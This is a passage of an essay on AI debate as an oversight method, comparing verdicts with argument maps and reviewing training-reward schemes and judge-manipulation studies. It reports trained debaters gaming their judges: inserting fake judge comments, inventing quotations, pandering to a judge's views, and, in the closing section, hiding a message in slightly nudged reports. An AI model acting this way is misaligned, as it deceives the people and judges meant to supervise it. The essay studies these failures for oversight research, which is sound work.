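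With plain instructions, the average correlation was 0.11 on both sets. The best method gave the models three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, which raised the average to 0.46 on the online debates and 0.35 on the play. Even with worked examples, the correlation for Llama 3 70B fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on the online debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play when the researchers shuffled the arguments without changing the links.

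These models date from 2024, and current ones may do better. A low correlation is also hard to interpret, because QuAD with equal starting strengths ignores the content of the arguments. It gives 0.5 to a silly argument that nobody answered and 0.25 to a good one that drew a single objection. A model that ranked the good argument higher would correlate less well with QuAD. The effect of shuffling is more worrying, since the order of the arguments shouldn't change their strength. If a mapper wants QuAD scores, a program can calculate them exactly from the map.

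### Counting the positions a reader could hold

Betz (2009), in *On degrees of justification*, proposed a measure that needs no starting strengths. It counts all the consistent positions a person could take in the debate. A claim's degree of justification is the share of those positions in which the claim is true.

A position marks every statement in the debate as true or false. Betz (2011), in *Justifying Inference to the Best Explanation as a Practical Meta-Syllogism*, gives three rules for a consistent position. Statements with the same meaning must get the same mark, contradictory statements must get opposite marks, and if all the premises of an argument are marked true, its conclusion must be too.

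With D accepted and A gone, the hospital debate has one reason for "yes" and one against. Suppose that accepting B commits a reader to "yes" and accepting C commits them to "no". Then there are four consistent positions:

| Choose the younger patient for her age? | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | True | False |
| Yes | False | False |
| No | False | True |
| No | False | False |

Two of the four positions accept "yes", so its degree of justification is 2/4. Suppose the mapper splits B into "he has already lived a long time" and "he has already had a career and a family", as two independent reasons. A reader who answers "yes" can accept both, either one alone, or neither, which makes four positions. A reader who answers "no" has to reject both but can still accept or reject C, which makes two. The score for "yes" rises to 4/6.

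In the original map, the mapper merged these two points into B. That looked like tidying up, but under Betz's measure it decides whether the answer gets 50% or 67%. The mapper could also link the points in other ways:

| How the mapper treats the two points | Score for "yes" |
|---|---|
| They mean the same | 2/4 |
| They are independent reasons | 4/6 |
| Anyone who accepts the first must accept the second | 3/5 |
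| They are a reason only when combined | 4/10 |

Betz's methods set conditions on how to draw the map. His earlier Bayesian approach, for example, assumes that people can reconstruct a debate so that the premises of arguments for the same conclusion are independent of each other. But value questions are full of points that overlap, such as a long life and a finished career, which are distinct but not fully independent. A debater who knew how the score worked would also have a motive to split its points into several.

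The measure also does not account for how much a reason matters. With n independent reasons for a claim and m against it, the score is 2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + 2ᵐ), so each extra reason doubles the odds for its side. The earlier example of a policy with two large benefits and eight small costs would score 4/260, or about 1.5%, even for a reader who thought the benefits outweighed all the costs together.

That reader would not appear in the count. Betz works with arguments whose premises guarantee their conclusions, but considerations don't guarantee theirs. Someone can sensibly accept all the benefits and all the costs and then weigh them. Under Betz's rules, that person contradicts themselves, because the benefits commit them to "yes" and the costs to "no". To include this reader, the mapper would have to add a premise about which reasons matter more, which would bring back the value ranking.

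Betz offers the score as an indicator of robustness, meaning how easily a person could keep a view as they take positions on the other statements in the debate. He says it is reasonable to want a robust position in a continuing controversy. But the score depends on how much of the controversy is on the map. In one of his examples, the better explanation of some evidence scored 0.19 and its rival 0.48 before he took the evidence into account. He attributes the low score partly to the example's small size, and says the effect would disappear if the map covered enough of the debate. An AI debate with a limited number of turns may not cover enough for that to happen.

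Betz also defines a measure that suits a map better, the conditional degree of justification, which counts only the positions that include what a particular reader already accepts. If a reader accepts B, "yes" scores 1, and if they accept C, it scores 0. Splitting B into two independent reasons changes neither result for a reader who accepts both halves. Software could let readers mark the statements they accept and then show them what else they are committed to. An unconditional score of 67% for "yes" would look much more like a verdict and would hide the mapper's choices.

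### Reasons that change sides

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends reasons holism, the view that a fact can be a reason for something in one situation and a reason against it in another. If a wall looks red, that is usually a reason to believe it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, the same appearance is a reason to believe the wall is blue. Dancy thinks moral reasons work the same way. Pleasure, for example, usually makes an action better, but a torturer's pleasure makes the torture worse.

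This is a problem for maps because every arrow has a fixed direction. Suppose the man of 70 spent forty years in prison for a crime he did not commit. His age normally suggests that he has had his share of life, but here it could be a reason to give him the bed, because he has so little time left to enjoy his freedom. Adding the imprisonment as an ordinary attack on B would cancel a reason for choosing the younger patient, but it would not show that the man's age now counts in his favour.

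A defender of maps can reply that an arrow only describes how a consideration bears on one question in one case. Dancy's holism allows this, because a fact can still count for or against something in a particular case. When the case changes, the mapper can redraw the arrows. That works for a map about these two patients, but the hospital wants a rule for future patients. The map can include the exceptions the debaters think of, but it can't include every exception. If Dancy is right, the rule needs to let doctors or patients argue that a usual reason doesn't apply or that it counts the other way.

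Holism is also a reason not to copy nodes between maps. Software can reuse the statement "the older patient has already had most of a normal lifespan" in a debate about pensions, but someone has to decide again what it supports there.

### Considerations that do not add up

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. He called such wholes organic unities. For example, Moore thought that a crime followed by punishment might be less bad than the same crime left unpunished, even though the punishment adds pain, which is also bad.

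Hospital policies can have this structure too. A lottery gives every patient an equal chance, while doctors using their judgement may notice things that a rule ignores. But if doctors can overrule the lottery whenever they like, patients no longer have an equal chance. A map that listed both advantages under the combined policy would make it look better than either policy alone.

This is a strong objection to scores that calculate an argument's strength from its separate supporters and attackers. It is a weaker objection to the three-way sorting, which doesn't add anything together. Still, an ordinary attack arrow has a single node at each end, so it cannot show two considerations that conflict with a third only when combined. The mapper can write a node about the combination, such as "letting doctors overrule the lottery removes the equal chance it was meant to give", and draw an arrow from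 it.

The mapper can't do this for every possible combination. Twenty considerations have more than a million combinations, most of which don't matter. The debaters have to find the ones that do, so a developer could instruct them to look for points that change one another's importance. A reader may also notice a combination that neither debater mentioned. If the map has no total score, the reader can take that combination into account without first having to dispute one.

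## What can debaters be trained on if nobody wins?

To train a debater, a developer has the model write several versions of the same turn, scores each one, and makes the model more likely to write like the versions that scored well. A verdict supplies the score. If one version of a reply wins six of the judge's eight votes and another wins three, the model learns to prefer the first. A map of considerations doesn't provide a score. Two maps of the hospital debate might differ in a dozen ways, and someone has to decide which debate was better before a model can learn from the difference.

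The verdict also gives each debater a reason to look for mistakes in the other's case. Because one debater gains what the other loses, exposing a false claim about life expectancy can help a debater as much as making a good point. If a developer stops declaring a winner and adds no other reward, neither debater gains anything by exposing the false claim.

### What training on verdicts achieved

Early attempts to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to report a significant improvement, on reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers. The most thorough test since then is the mathematics experiment that Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in August 2026.

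The researchers trained a single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as both proposer and critic on competition-style problems. The judge was a smaller, fixed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the test problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, so the experiment imitates people supervising a system that is better than they are. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

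For comparison, they trained the same model without a critic, rewarding it whenever the judge accepted its solution. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell, because it had learned to exploit the judge. It inserted fake comments from the judge or the critic, and was doing so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. It also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

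With a critic, the judge remained about as good at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6%. A third version, trained directly on the answer key, reached 77.3%. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between training on a judge and training on the correct answers, although the gain was only about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. Someone without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that still works if they train for too long.

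Extra turns helped only when the judge was weak. The researchers weakened it by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. This judge did worst without a critic, better with one, and best when the proposer could also answer the criticism. With that rebuttal, a model trained with the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and no rebuttal.

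The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs, its messages grew much longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long criticisms. Limits of 50 to 150 words solved this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. Against the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to such exploitation unless developers restrict the players. They also discuss a similar experiment in which training improved the proposer's answers even though the critic had learned to win with spurious objections.

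Another result suggests that good instructions alone may not produce good maps, because debaters are unlikely to keep following an instruction to be fair or thorough if training rewards something else. The standard instructions told the critic to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because conceding earned no reward. A critic instructed to attack ended up behaving the same way. A proposer instructed to give wrong answers learned during training to ignore that instruction and solve the problems.

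Kenton and colleagues report that, in preliminary runs, debates that allowed a draw did no better than training without a critic. This is a reason to worry about debates that nobody ever wins, but they give few details of these runs, and a draw that rewards both sides equally is only one way to train debaters without a winner.

All of these results come from mathematics problems with checkable answers. Kenton and colleagues expect subjective questions to be harder for a judge, because there is no correct answer to help it tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one. They say the most critical open problem is whether their results transfer to questions without checkable answers.

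### How much comes from the first objection

Most of the benefit of debate seems to come from the critic's first message, so a replacement for the verdict may not have to keep the debaters arguing for many turns. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. The critic was free to agree or disagree with the proposed answer.

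In three of the five pairings, the judge's score (the average of its F1 for right answers and for wrong ones) was 7 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. When the researchers removed every turn after the critic's opening, the judges did just as well. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and debate made no difference. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by the same researchers, adds mathematics problems and concludes that a judge needs a minimum level of ability to benefit from debate.

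Elasky and colleagues did not train their debaters, and they leave open whether later turns are useful in training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, simulated training by generating 50 answers to each question and favouring those that a judge scored highest. On programming problems, this selection made the answers more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic removed the effect. Letting the proposer then reply to the critic helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

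Also selecting the strongest criticisms made no measurable difference to accuracy, but the main test covered only 28 questions and could easily have missed a small benefit. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a critic had to learn alongside the proposer to be of any use. It is still unclear how much training a critic needs.

These findings are mostly good news for mapping. A reward may only have to motivate one serious objection to each claim, which is easier than sustaining a long exchange. But a reply that doesn't change a judge's accuracy can still add a consideration to the map. In the hospital debate, for example, the younger patient's heart disease came up only in the last turn.

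### Training on verdicts that readers never see

A developer could use the verdict for training but withhold it from readers. The judge would pick a winner to determine the debaters' rewards, and the mapper would work from the transcript alone. The debaters would still have a reason to attack each other's errors, and developers could use what Kenton and colleagues learned about word limits and extra turns. No published experiment appears to have tested this arrangement on value questions.

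Its weakness is that the judge's ranking of values would still influence the map. Suppose the judge gives the most weight to saving years of life, much like the model judges that Radharapu and colleagues studied. Over thousands of debates, the debater arguing against choosing by age would learn that appeals to equal treatment lose and that objections about life expectancy win. It would stop making the appeal, and C, the claim that both patients have an equal right to the bed, would disappear from the map. The verdicts used in training would have removed a consideration, even though the map shows readers no verdict.

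A developer could reduce this bias by giving the judge a different ranking of values in each training debate and keeping it secret from the debaters. Suppose half the judges put equal treatment first and half put saving life first. A debater who talks only about life expectancy will appeal to half of them, while one who also raises equal treatment can appeal to all of them. Debaters would then learn to address every ranking on the developer's list. This would work only if the judge followed its assigned ranking, and the developer would still have to decide which rankings to include.

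Developers could also train debaters with verdicts only on questions with known answers, then have them debate value questions without further training. They could check each verdict against the answer key and discard the wrong ones. The debaters would learn to find false claims and gaps in reasoning. This is useful practice for debates about values, where some objections, such as the one about heart disease, are purely factual.

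However, the wrong habits may transfer. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained learned to point out skipped steps, but it also learned to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, and such quibbles would clutter a map. In another test, the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems and found that skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics. They suggest that a judge has the same weaknesses whatever the question, while mathematical skills are more specific. If they are right, skill at convincing the judge is also the skill most likely to transfer to value questions. Debaters working on mathematics problems also get no practice at thinking of what a patient's family might care about.

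Developers can avoid rewarding persuasion by scoring the critic against the answer key. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic learned to label solutions as right or wrong when rewarded for correct labels, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. Recognising an error seems easier to learn than convincing someone else of it. The difficulty of learning to convince may matter less for a map, because a mapper needs to know where the error is and can ask for a written explanation.

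### Rewarding claims that survive

A judge could score each node instead of the whole debate. A claim would earn a point if it survived every challenge, and an attack would earn one if it succeeded, so debaters would learn to make claims they can defend. The judge would also face narrower questions, such as whether the woman's heart disease cancels out her advantage in years.

They would also learn to make claims that nobody would bother to attack, such as "both patients are seriously ill." It also isn't clear how to score B, the claim that the older patient has already had most of a normal lifespan, and C, since they attack each other. If the judge chooses between them, it is giving a verdict again, but if neither earns anything, the debaters will learn to avoid contested values, which are the main reason for making the map. It would be better to reward any node that a reader could accept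 under at least one ranking of values. On the hospital map, B, C and D would each earn a point. A, the claim that the younger patient would gain more years, would earn nothing because the heart disease objection (D) defeats it.

Scoring nodes requires reliable labels for individual claims, which are hard to get even for factual questions. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two models on questions about long texts: a prover, which broke a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator, which gave the probability that each was true. The prover then chose one of these to break down further, and this repeated until a stronger model could check the last claim. The estimator's penalty was the square of its error. For a claim it gave a probability of 0.8, it lost 0.04 points if the claim was true and 0.64 if it was false.

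Neither model improved reliably. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the smaller claims often had little to do with the larger ones they were meant to support. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the incentives and how models learn, and say that scale alone doesn't explain it. But their models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters and their labels were noisy, so they can't rule out that a larger model with cleaner labels would succeed. A claim like C poses a deeper problem, because nobody can label it true or false.

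In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski proposed a different way to score each turn, meant to make debaters concede when they have no honest reply. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new message appears to defeat the previous one. If it does, its author gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. Conceding or giving an unconvincing reply scores 0.

In Demski's example, someone asks what to do with a $100 bill. The first debater suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests bringing doughnuts to work instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts. The second concedes. Each debater has won one exchange and lost one, so both finish with a score of −1.

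The penalty has to be larger than the reward to discourage bluffing. Suppose a debater has run out of honest replies but could make a misleading one. The debater gains 1 point when the judge accepts the reply and loses the penalty if the opponent then exposes it. Let p be the chance that the debate ends before the opponent can answer. With a penalty of 1, the bluff is worth 1 − (1 − p) = p on average, which is positive whenever p is above zero. With a penalty of 2, it is worth 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is negative whenever p is less than one half. If p is 0.1, bluffing gains 0.1 points under the first rule and loses 0.8 under the second, so under the second rule it is better to concede.

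Honest concessions would be valuable on a map because they show what both sides accept. But Demski's rule works only if misleading arguments are easier to refute than honest ones. If a debater can find a convincing reply to anything, an opponent who is right may still concede immediately to avoid losing 2 points. Rohin Shah, later one of Kenton's co-authors, argued in the comments that if every argument has a convincing reply, no scoring rule can make honesty the only stable strategy. Demski conceded that the unequal payoffs have their claimed benefit only under odd assumptions, and that debate would probably fail under those assumptions anyway.

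The rule also fits value questions badly, because a reader who thinks B outweighs C has not defeated C. A debater who introduces a new, independent reason earns nothing, because the reason doesn't defeat the previous message, and loses 2 points if the opponent defeats it. Debaters would have no incentive to add considerations, and honest ones would concede so quickly that the transcript would contain little to map.

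### Scoring the argument graph

A program can score a debate without a judge. *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, by Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, adapts PageRank, which Google used to rank a web page by the links it receives from other highly ranked pages. In their version, ArgRank, a language model rates how strongly each statement in a debate supports every other statement, from 0 for a full attack to 1 for full support. A statement scores well if other high-scoring statements support it. Each debater's score is the average for its own statements, scaled so that the debaters' scores add to 1. The researchers then trained a model called DebateGPT to raise its ArgRank score in debates against itself.

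Since the scores add up to 1, one debater can gain only if another loses, so there is still a winner even though a program has replaced the judge. In 35 test debates, ArgRank picked the same winner as the majority of three human judges 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. A more traditional method agreed with the majority 80% of the time, but the researchers had to enter the arguments by hand and state which ones took priority. On a value question, those priorities would be somebody's ranking of values.

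DebateGPT's training had little clear effect. The final version beat the untrained one in 59% of 64 debates, or about 38 wins. If the two versions were equally likely to win each debate, the final version would still win at least that many about one time in twelve.

One weak point was the model that rated support between statements. In one test, the largest version did no better than chance at telling valid inferences from a common fallacy, and the smallest did best. Newer models would probably give better ratings, but debaters would still have an incentive to repeat themselves, because a restatement supports the original statement about as strongly as anything could. A debater could raise its average score this way, but the resulting map would contain fewer distinct considerations.

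*Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) reports more success with formal rules for evaluating argument graphs. Training on these rules helped a model learn to score arguments. The researchers also used the rules to train a model to write arguments, which is the skill debaters need, but the results were mixed and the benefit was modest.

### Paying for information and coverage

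None of the schemes so far rewards a debater for filling a gap in the map. Bricman and colleagues quote a proposal by the philosophers Jaakko Hintikka and Esa Saarinen that comes closer. In their dialogue game, a player's payoff depends on how much information the player's claims contain when taken together. A common measure of information is the negative base-2 logarithm of a claim's probability, so a claim with a one-in-eight chance of being true contains 3 bits.

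Under this rule, "she could live another fifty years" would score higher than "young people usually live longer." That would push models towards specific points, where Kim and colleagues found them weaker than human writers. Repeating a claim wouldn't raise the score, because it doesn't make the claims taken together any less probable.

A developer could reward debaters for how much information their claims contain, measured by how unlikely each claim is. But an unlikely falsehood would score higher than a likely truth, so debaters would also have to prove their claims. The measure also requires a probability for each claim, and nobody can give a probability that two patients have an equal right to a bed. The developer could instead measure how much each consideration changes a reader's opinion, but that would reward debaters for swaying readers.

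Scoring debaters by counting considerations doesn't require probabilities. The simplest rule gives 1 point per node. Suppose the first debater's only reason is that the older man has had his turn. Splitting it into "he has lived a long time," "his life is mostly behind him" and "he has had his share of years" earns the debater 3 points instead of 1, without adding a new consideration to the map.

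Another rule rewards each node only for what the map would lose without it. A unique reason still scores 1. If two nodes make the same point, removing either one loses nothing, so both score 0. This stops debaters from padding their case, but it penalizes two debaters who independently raise an obvious consideration. A debater could also erase an opponent's score by repeating the opponent's points.

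The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a shared reward, avoids both results. To calculate it, imagine adding the nodes to the map in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes when it arrives. With two duplicates, whichever comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each earns one half. The table shows what one reason earns in total:

| Reward for each node | One node | Two duplicates | Three duplicates |
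|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| What the map would lose without it | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 (½ each) | 1 (⅓ each) |

A debater can still gain by repeating a point that both debaters have made. Each starts with half the credit for the point, but if one repeats it, that debater has two of the three copies and gets two thirds of the credit. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) studies this problem in data markets, where a seller can pose as two sellers and offer the same data twice. It proves that the Shapley value does not prevent sellers from gaining this way. Under a related rule, the Banzhaf value, the seller's total stays the same.

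The Banzhaf value averages a node's contribution over every set of other nodes, instead of every order. With three copies, each earns one quarter, so the debater who repeated the point still earns one half in total. However, the opponent's share falls from one half to one quarter, which is a problem if the debaters care about their relative scores. A simpler solution in AI debate is for a program to pool each debater's nodes before dividing the reward, since the developer knows which debater wrote each one. Both debaters then earn one half, however often they repeat themselves.

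All of these calculations depend on the mapper recognising duplicates. If the mapper misses them, splitting a point increases a debater's reward under every rule in the table, as it did with Betz's scores.

Developers can train a model to cover many perspectives, at least without an opponent. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* rewarded a model for covering people's perspectives on a question and for keeping its own perspectives distinct from one another, with coverage counting five times as much. Without the reward for distinctness, the model covered nearly as many human perspectives, but its own became much less distinct. The trained models wrote shorter answers than untrained ones, so they had not simply learned to list more. But the reward depended on comparison with a set of human perspectives, which someone would first have to collect for a new value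 question.

### Rewarding coverage and refutation together

A reward for coverage alone gives debaters little reason to refute each other. To find the heart disease objection, the second debater had to check the first debater's claim against the patient's records. If every new node earns a reward of 1, that objection earns no more than a remark that choosing by age might upset the staff. And if refuted claims come off the map and the debaters share a reward for its final size, a successful refutation lowers the reward for both. Their best strategy is then to list everything that comes to mind and ignore each other's mistakes.

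A mixed reward would have to pay for refutations as well. It would also have to distinguish a refuted claim, which is false or irrelevant, from a consideration that some readers merely think is outweighed. One version could work like this:

- A distinct, relevant consideration earns 1 if a reader could accept it under at least one ranking of values.
- A successful attack on a fact or an inference earns the attacker 1 and costs the author of the refuted claim 1.
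- A debater who withdraws a refuted claim loses nothing, and the attacker still earns 1.
- A failed attack costs the attacker a penalty, c.

In the hospital debate, the first debater would lose 1 point for A and earn 1 for B, for a total of 0. Withdrawing A after the heart disease objection would have raised this to 1. The second debater would earn 1 for C and 1 for the successful attack, for a total of 2. The higher total means that the second debater contributed more to the map, not that the hospital should ignore age. B and C earn the same, so the debaters gain nothing by guessing which value the judge prefers.

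The size of c determines how often debaters object. If an attack has a probability s of succeeding, its expected reward is positive when s is greater than c / (1 + c). With c at 1, a debater should attack only when success is more likely than not. With c at ¼, the threshold falls to one in five. A low penalty would bring out more real objections, but also more quibbles like the one about complex numbers. Letting debaters withdraw claims without penalty has a similar effect because they can try out doubtful claims, which suits a map as long as the opponent checks them.

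A judge would still have to decide which considerations are relevant and which attacks succeed, and a critic that invents quotations about a mathematics problem could also invent them about a patient. But the judge's decisions would be narrower, and people could check a random sample of the factual ones against the evidence. They couldn't check relevance this way, so a debater would probably learn to cheat by adding points that sound relevant but make no difference to anyone's decision. The mixed reward is only a sketch, and someone would have to train debaters on it to find out how quickly they learn to do this.

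### How much weaker the signal becomes

In principle, a debater could learn almost as much about facts and reasoning without a winner, because the judge can reward a successful refutation without answering the main question. Debaters could learn more about coverage than they do now, since a verdict gives them no reason to mention minor considerations. They would lose the feedback a verdict gives on how much each value matters, but this does little harm because that feedback reflects one judge's ranking and nobody can check it. The more serious problem, in practice, is that the developer has to combine several scores instead of using one, and each score gives debaters something new to exploit.

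The evidence so far is much less favourable to giving up verdicts altogether. Verdicts have worked as a training signal in a careful experiment on mathematics, while a coverage reward has worked only for a single model with no opponent. Node-by-node scoring, ArgRank and debates with draws have all given poor results, although the tests were small or preliminary. Nobody has shown that any of these rewards, including the verdict, trains good debaters on value questions.

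How much this matters depends on what the developer wants from the debate. A developer who only wants a map may not need to train the debaters, since the critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments were often useful without debate training. But Irving and colleagues designed AI debate to produce a system whose answers people could trust without holding a debate each time. A developer with that goal could reasonably keep training on verdicts for questions with checkable answers and add something like the mixed reward for value questions. The checkable questions could then be used to make sure that debaters don't get worse at finding mistakes as they learn to raise more considerations.

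## Does removing the verdict make the judge harder to manipulate?

Under the mixed reward, debaters earn reward for considerations and refutations instead of for winning the judge over, but a judge who is impressed by long speeches will still be impressed by them. Judge manipulation means influencing a judge through features that do not bear on the merits, and it can happen in two ways.

In the incentive route, debaters learn during training to exploit the judge, which researchers call judge hacking. For example, if a debater gets more reward when the judge sides with it, and the judge tends to side with longer speeches, training produces longer speeches. The model that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic learned to fake comments from its judge. In the influence route, the way an argument is written may sway a reader even if no debater learned to write that way on purpose.

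Removing the verdict affects manipulation only by changing the debater's incentives, and only if the developer also removes the verdict from training. A debater trained on verdicts that readers never see still has the same incentive to manipulate, and its manipulative habits will appear in the transcript that the mapper works from.

Dropping verdicts also leaves other causes of pandering to the judge in place. In a 2025 study of moral and opinion questions, Carro and colleagues described to models a judge whose outlook clashed with the models' own views, then asked which side they wanted to defend. The models often switched to the side that would suit the judge, but rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. The researchers had not trained these models to debate, so the tendency must have come from earlier training, probably on human approval.

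### How far rhetoric moves people

The clearest measurement of the influence route comes from detective stories. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models debate who was guilty in four short mysteries. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, in three speeches each. The researchers then had a model rewrite one side's last two speeches using one of four tricks:

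- anchoring, which keeps returning to the facts the debater presented first
- logical fallacies, such as a false choice between two options
- jargon that sounds legal or forensic but adds nothing
- verbosity

The researchers tried every trick on both sides of every mystery, in two versions each, which made 68 debates including the four originals. Each of the 369 participants read one debate without having seen the story, then said who they thought the culprit was.

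The tricks shifted choices by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). When the first speaker used a trick, 66.9% of participants chose the first speaker's suspect, compared with 49.7% when the second speaker used one, and the shift is half that difference. The estimates for single tricks ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant on its own. The verbose speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so part of their effect may have been legitimate.

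Two features of the design probably make the effect look larger than it would be in a live debate. The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it moved the decision of at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and moved none in the opposite direction. They also left the opponent's speeches as they were, so nobody pointed out the padding or the fallacy. On the other hand, these debaters were only following written instructions, and a model trained against a judge over thousands of debates might find tricks that work better.

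In the study by Liu and colleagues, participants were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. The AI judge in the 2025 study by Carro and colleagues favoured the second speaker instead. However, Liu and colleagues kept the same speaking order throughout each mystery, and accuracy varied from 29% to 72% across the four mysteries. Speaking first may only appear to be an advantage because the debater accusing the real culprit happened to speak first in the easier mysteries.

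People who identified the manipulated side of a debate were no better than others at naming the culprit. Only 30% of those who read a manipulated debate could tell which side was manipulated, and 49% of those who read an untouched debate also reported bias. People who identified the manipulated side followed it less often than others did (48% against 63%), but the researchers had manipulated true and false accusations equally often, so someone who distrusted that side rejected good cases as well as bad ones.

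Eight participants decided mainly by looking for contradictions, and they seemed harder to sway. Two of them sided with the manipulated debater, compared with 119 of the other 188 who explained their choice. But eight people are too few to support a conclusion, and all of them had read the easiest mystery.

Making a map would remove some of these tricks before readers saw them. The mapper merges padding with the point it repeats and restates jargon in plain words. If someone notices a fallacy, the mapper can show that objection as an undercut. This protection comes from rewriting the arguments, so a map that named a winner would provide it too. It works only if the mapper has not fallen for the trick.

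### What judges already believe

Other experiments are more encouraging about human judges, including those who start out wrong. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific developments. About half the judges began with a false general belief about their topic, such as that no aircraft can reliably fly faster than sound. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, human judges chose the true statement 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. Judges who questioned a single adviser did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

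The improvement is real but modest, since guessing would give 50%. Weaker AI judges mostly did not benefit from debate. It significantly helped GPT-5.2, whose accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also instructed some AI judges to hold a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the true statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved under the same instruction, but only from 3.5% to 20.2%.

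Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested more emotive material in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, with a single adviser (consultancy). Judges with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Only 39.5% of these judges kept a correct initial answer when a single adviser argued for a false one. Sceptical judges also finished more accurate after debates than after consultancies, but not significantly so.

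Much of the protection against manipulation in these experiments seems to come from the opposing debater. A person who hears only one persuasive adviser can easily lose a correct belief, and a second debater makes this less likely. A map can keep that benefit without a verdict, as long as it includes the opponent's objections.

Reading both sides doesn't always help, though. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people answer hard questions with a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading the arguments made no difference to accuracy overall, but it helped on the questions where the model was wrong. In a second study, participants checked the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the false ones.

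A judge that has already decided is also hard to manipulate, but for a bad reason. In their 2025 study, Carro and colleagues ran many debates on each moral question, with different debaters. The AI judge chose the same side about 85% of the time, and the researchers suspect its prior beliefs were responsible, though better arguments on one side would produce the same pattern. Still, if a judge always puts saving lives first, neither jargon nor a good argument about equal treatment will change its verdict on the hospital bed.

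The debaters' beliefs also matter, since models in the same study were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. If both debaters are copies of one model, one of them must argue against the model's own view, so verdicts will tend to favour that view without anyone intending it. A map may be less biased in this way, because debaters in that study often made better arguments when they argued against their own beliefs, and a mapper records the reasons but little of the persuasion.

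### Measuring manipulation without an answer key

All the experiments with human judges used questions with known answers, which researchers need to measure accuracy. Carro and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that the topics on which people hold the strongest beliefs, such as divisive political ones, often have no agreed answer.

But manipulation is easier to measure than accuracy. To calculate the 8.6-point shift, Liu and colleagues needed to know which side had used a trick, but not who had committed the crime. Researchers could therefore repeat the experiment with the hospital bed, writing two versions of the debate that contain the same reasons but add jargon to different sides. If readers of the two versions gave different answers on average, the jargon must have influenced them.

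The researchers could then have a mapper turn both versions into maps and show those to new readers. The difference would disappear if mapping filtered out the trick and remain if the mapper passed it on. Adding a verdict to half of the maps would show whether leaving it out changes how much readers are influenced. This experiment would test the claim directly without an answer key.

### Slant without false statements

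Debaters can also steer a reader by choosing which true things to mention. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is unsafe by choosing evidence that points to neglected maintenance. The verdict is correct and every statement is accurate, but the transcript also makes a case against whoever maintained the bridge, which nobody asked the judge to consider.

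The proof uses a formal version of debate with many small steps. At each step, one debater reports a probability, and the opponent can challenge a report that is too far off. Suppose the debater nudges every report slightly, in a direction that depends on the hidden message. If the nudges are small enough, the opponent can't challenge any single report, and the debater's chance of winning hardly changes. But the information the nudges carry about the message grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the nudge's size, until the transcript reveals the message completely. A debater who halves the nudge needs four times as many steps for the same guarantee.

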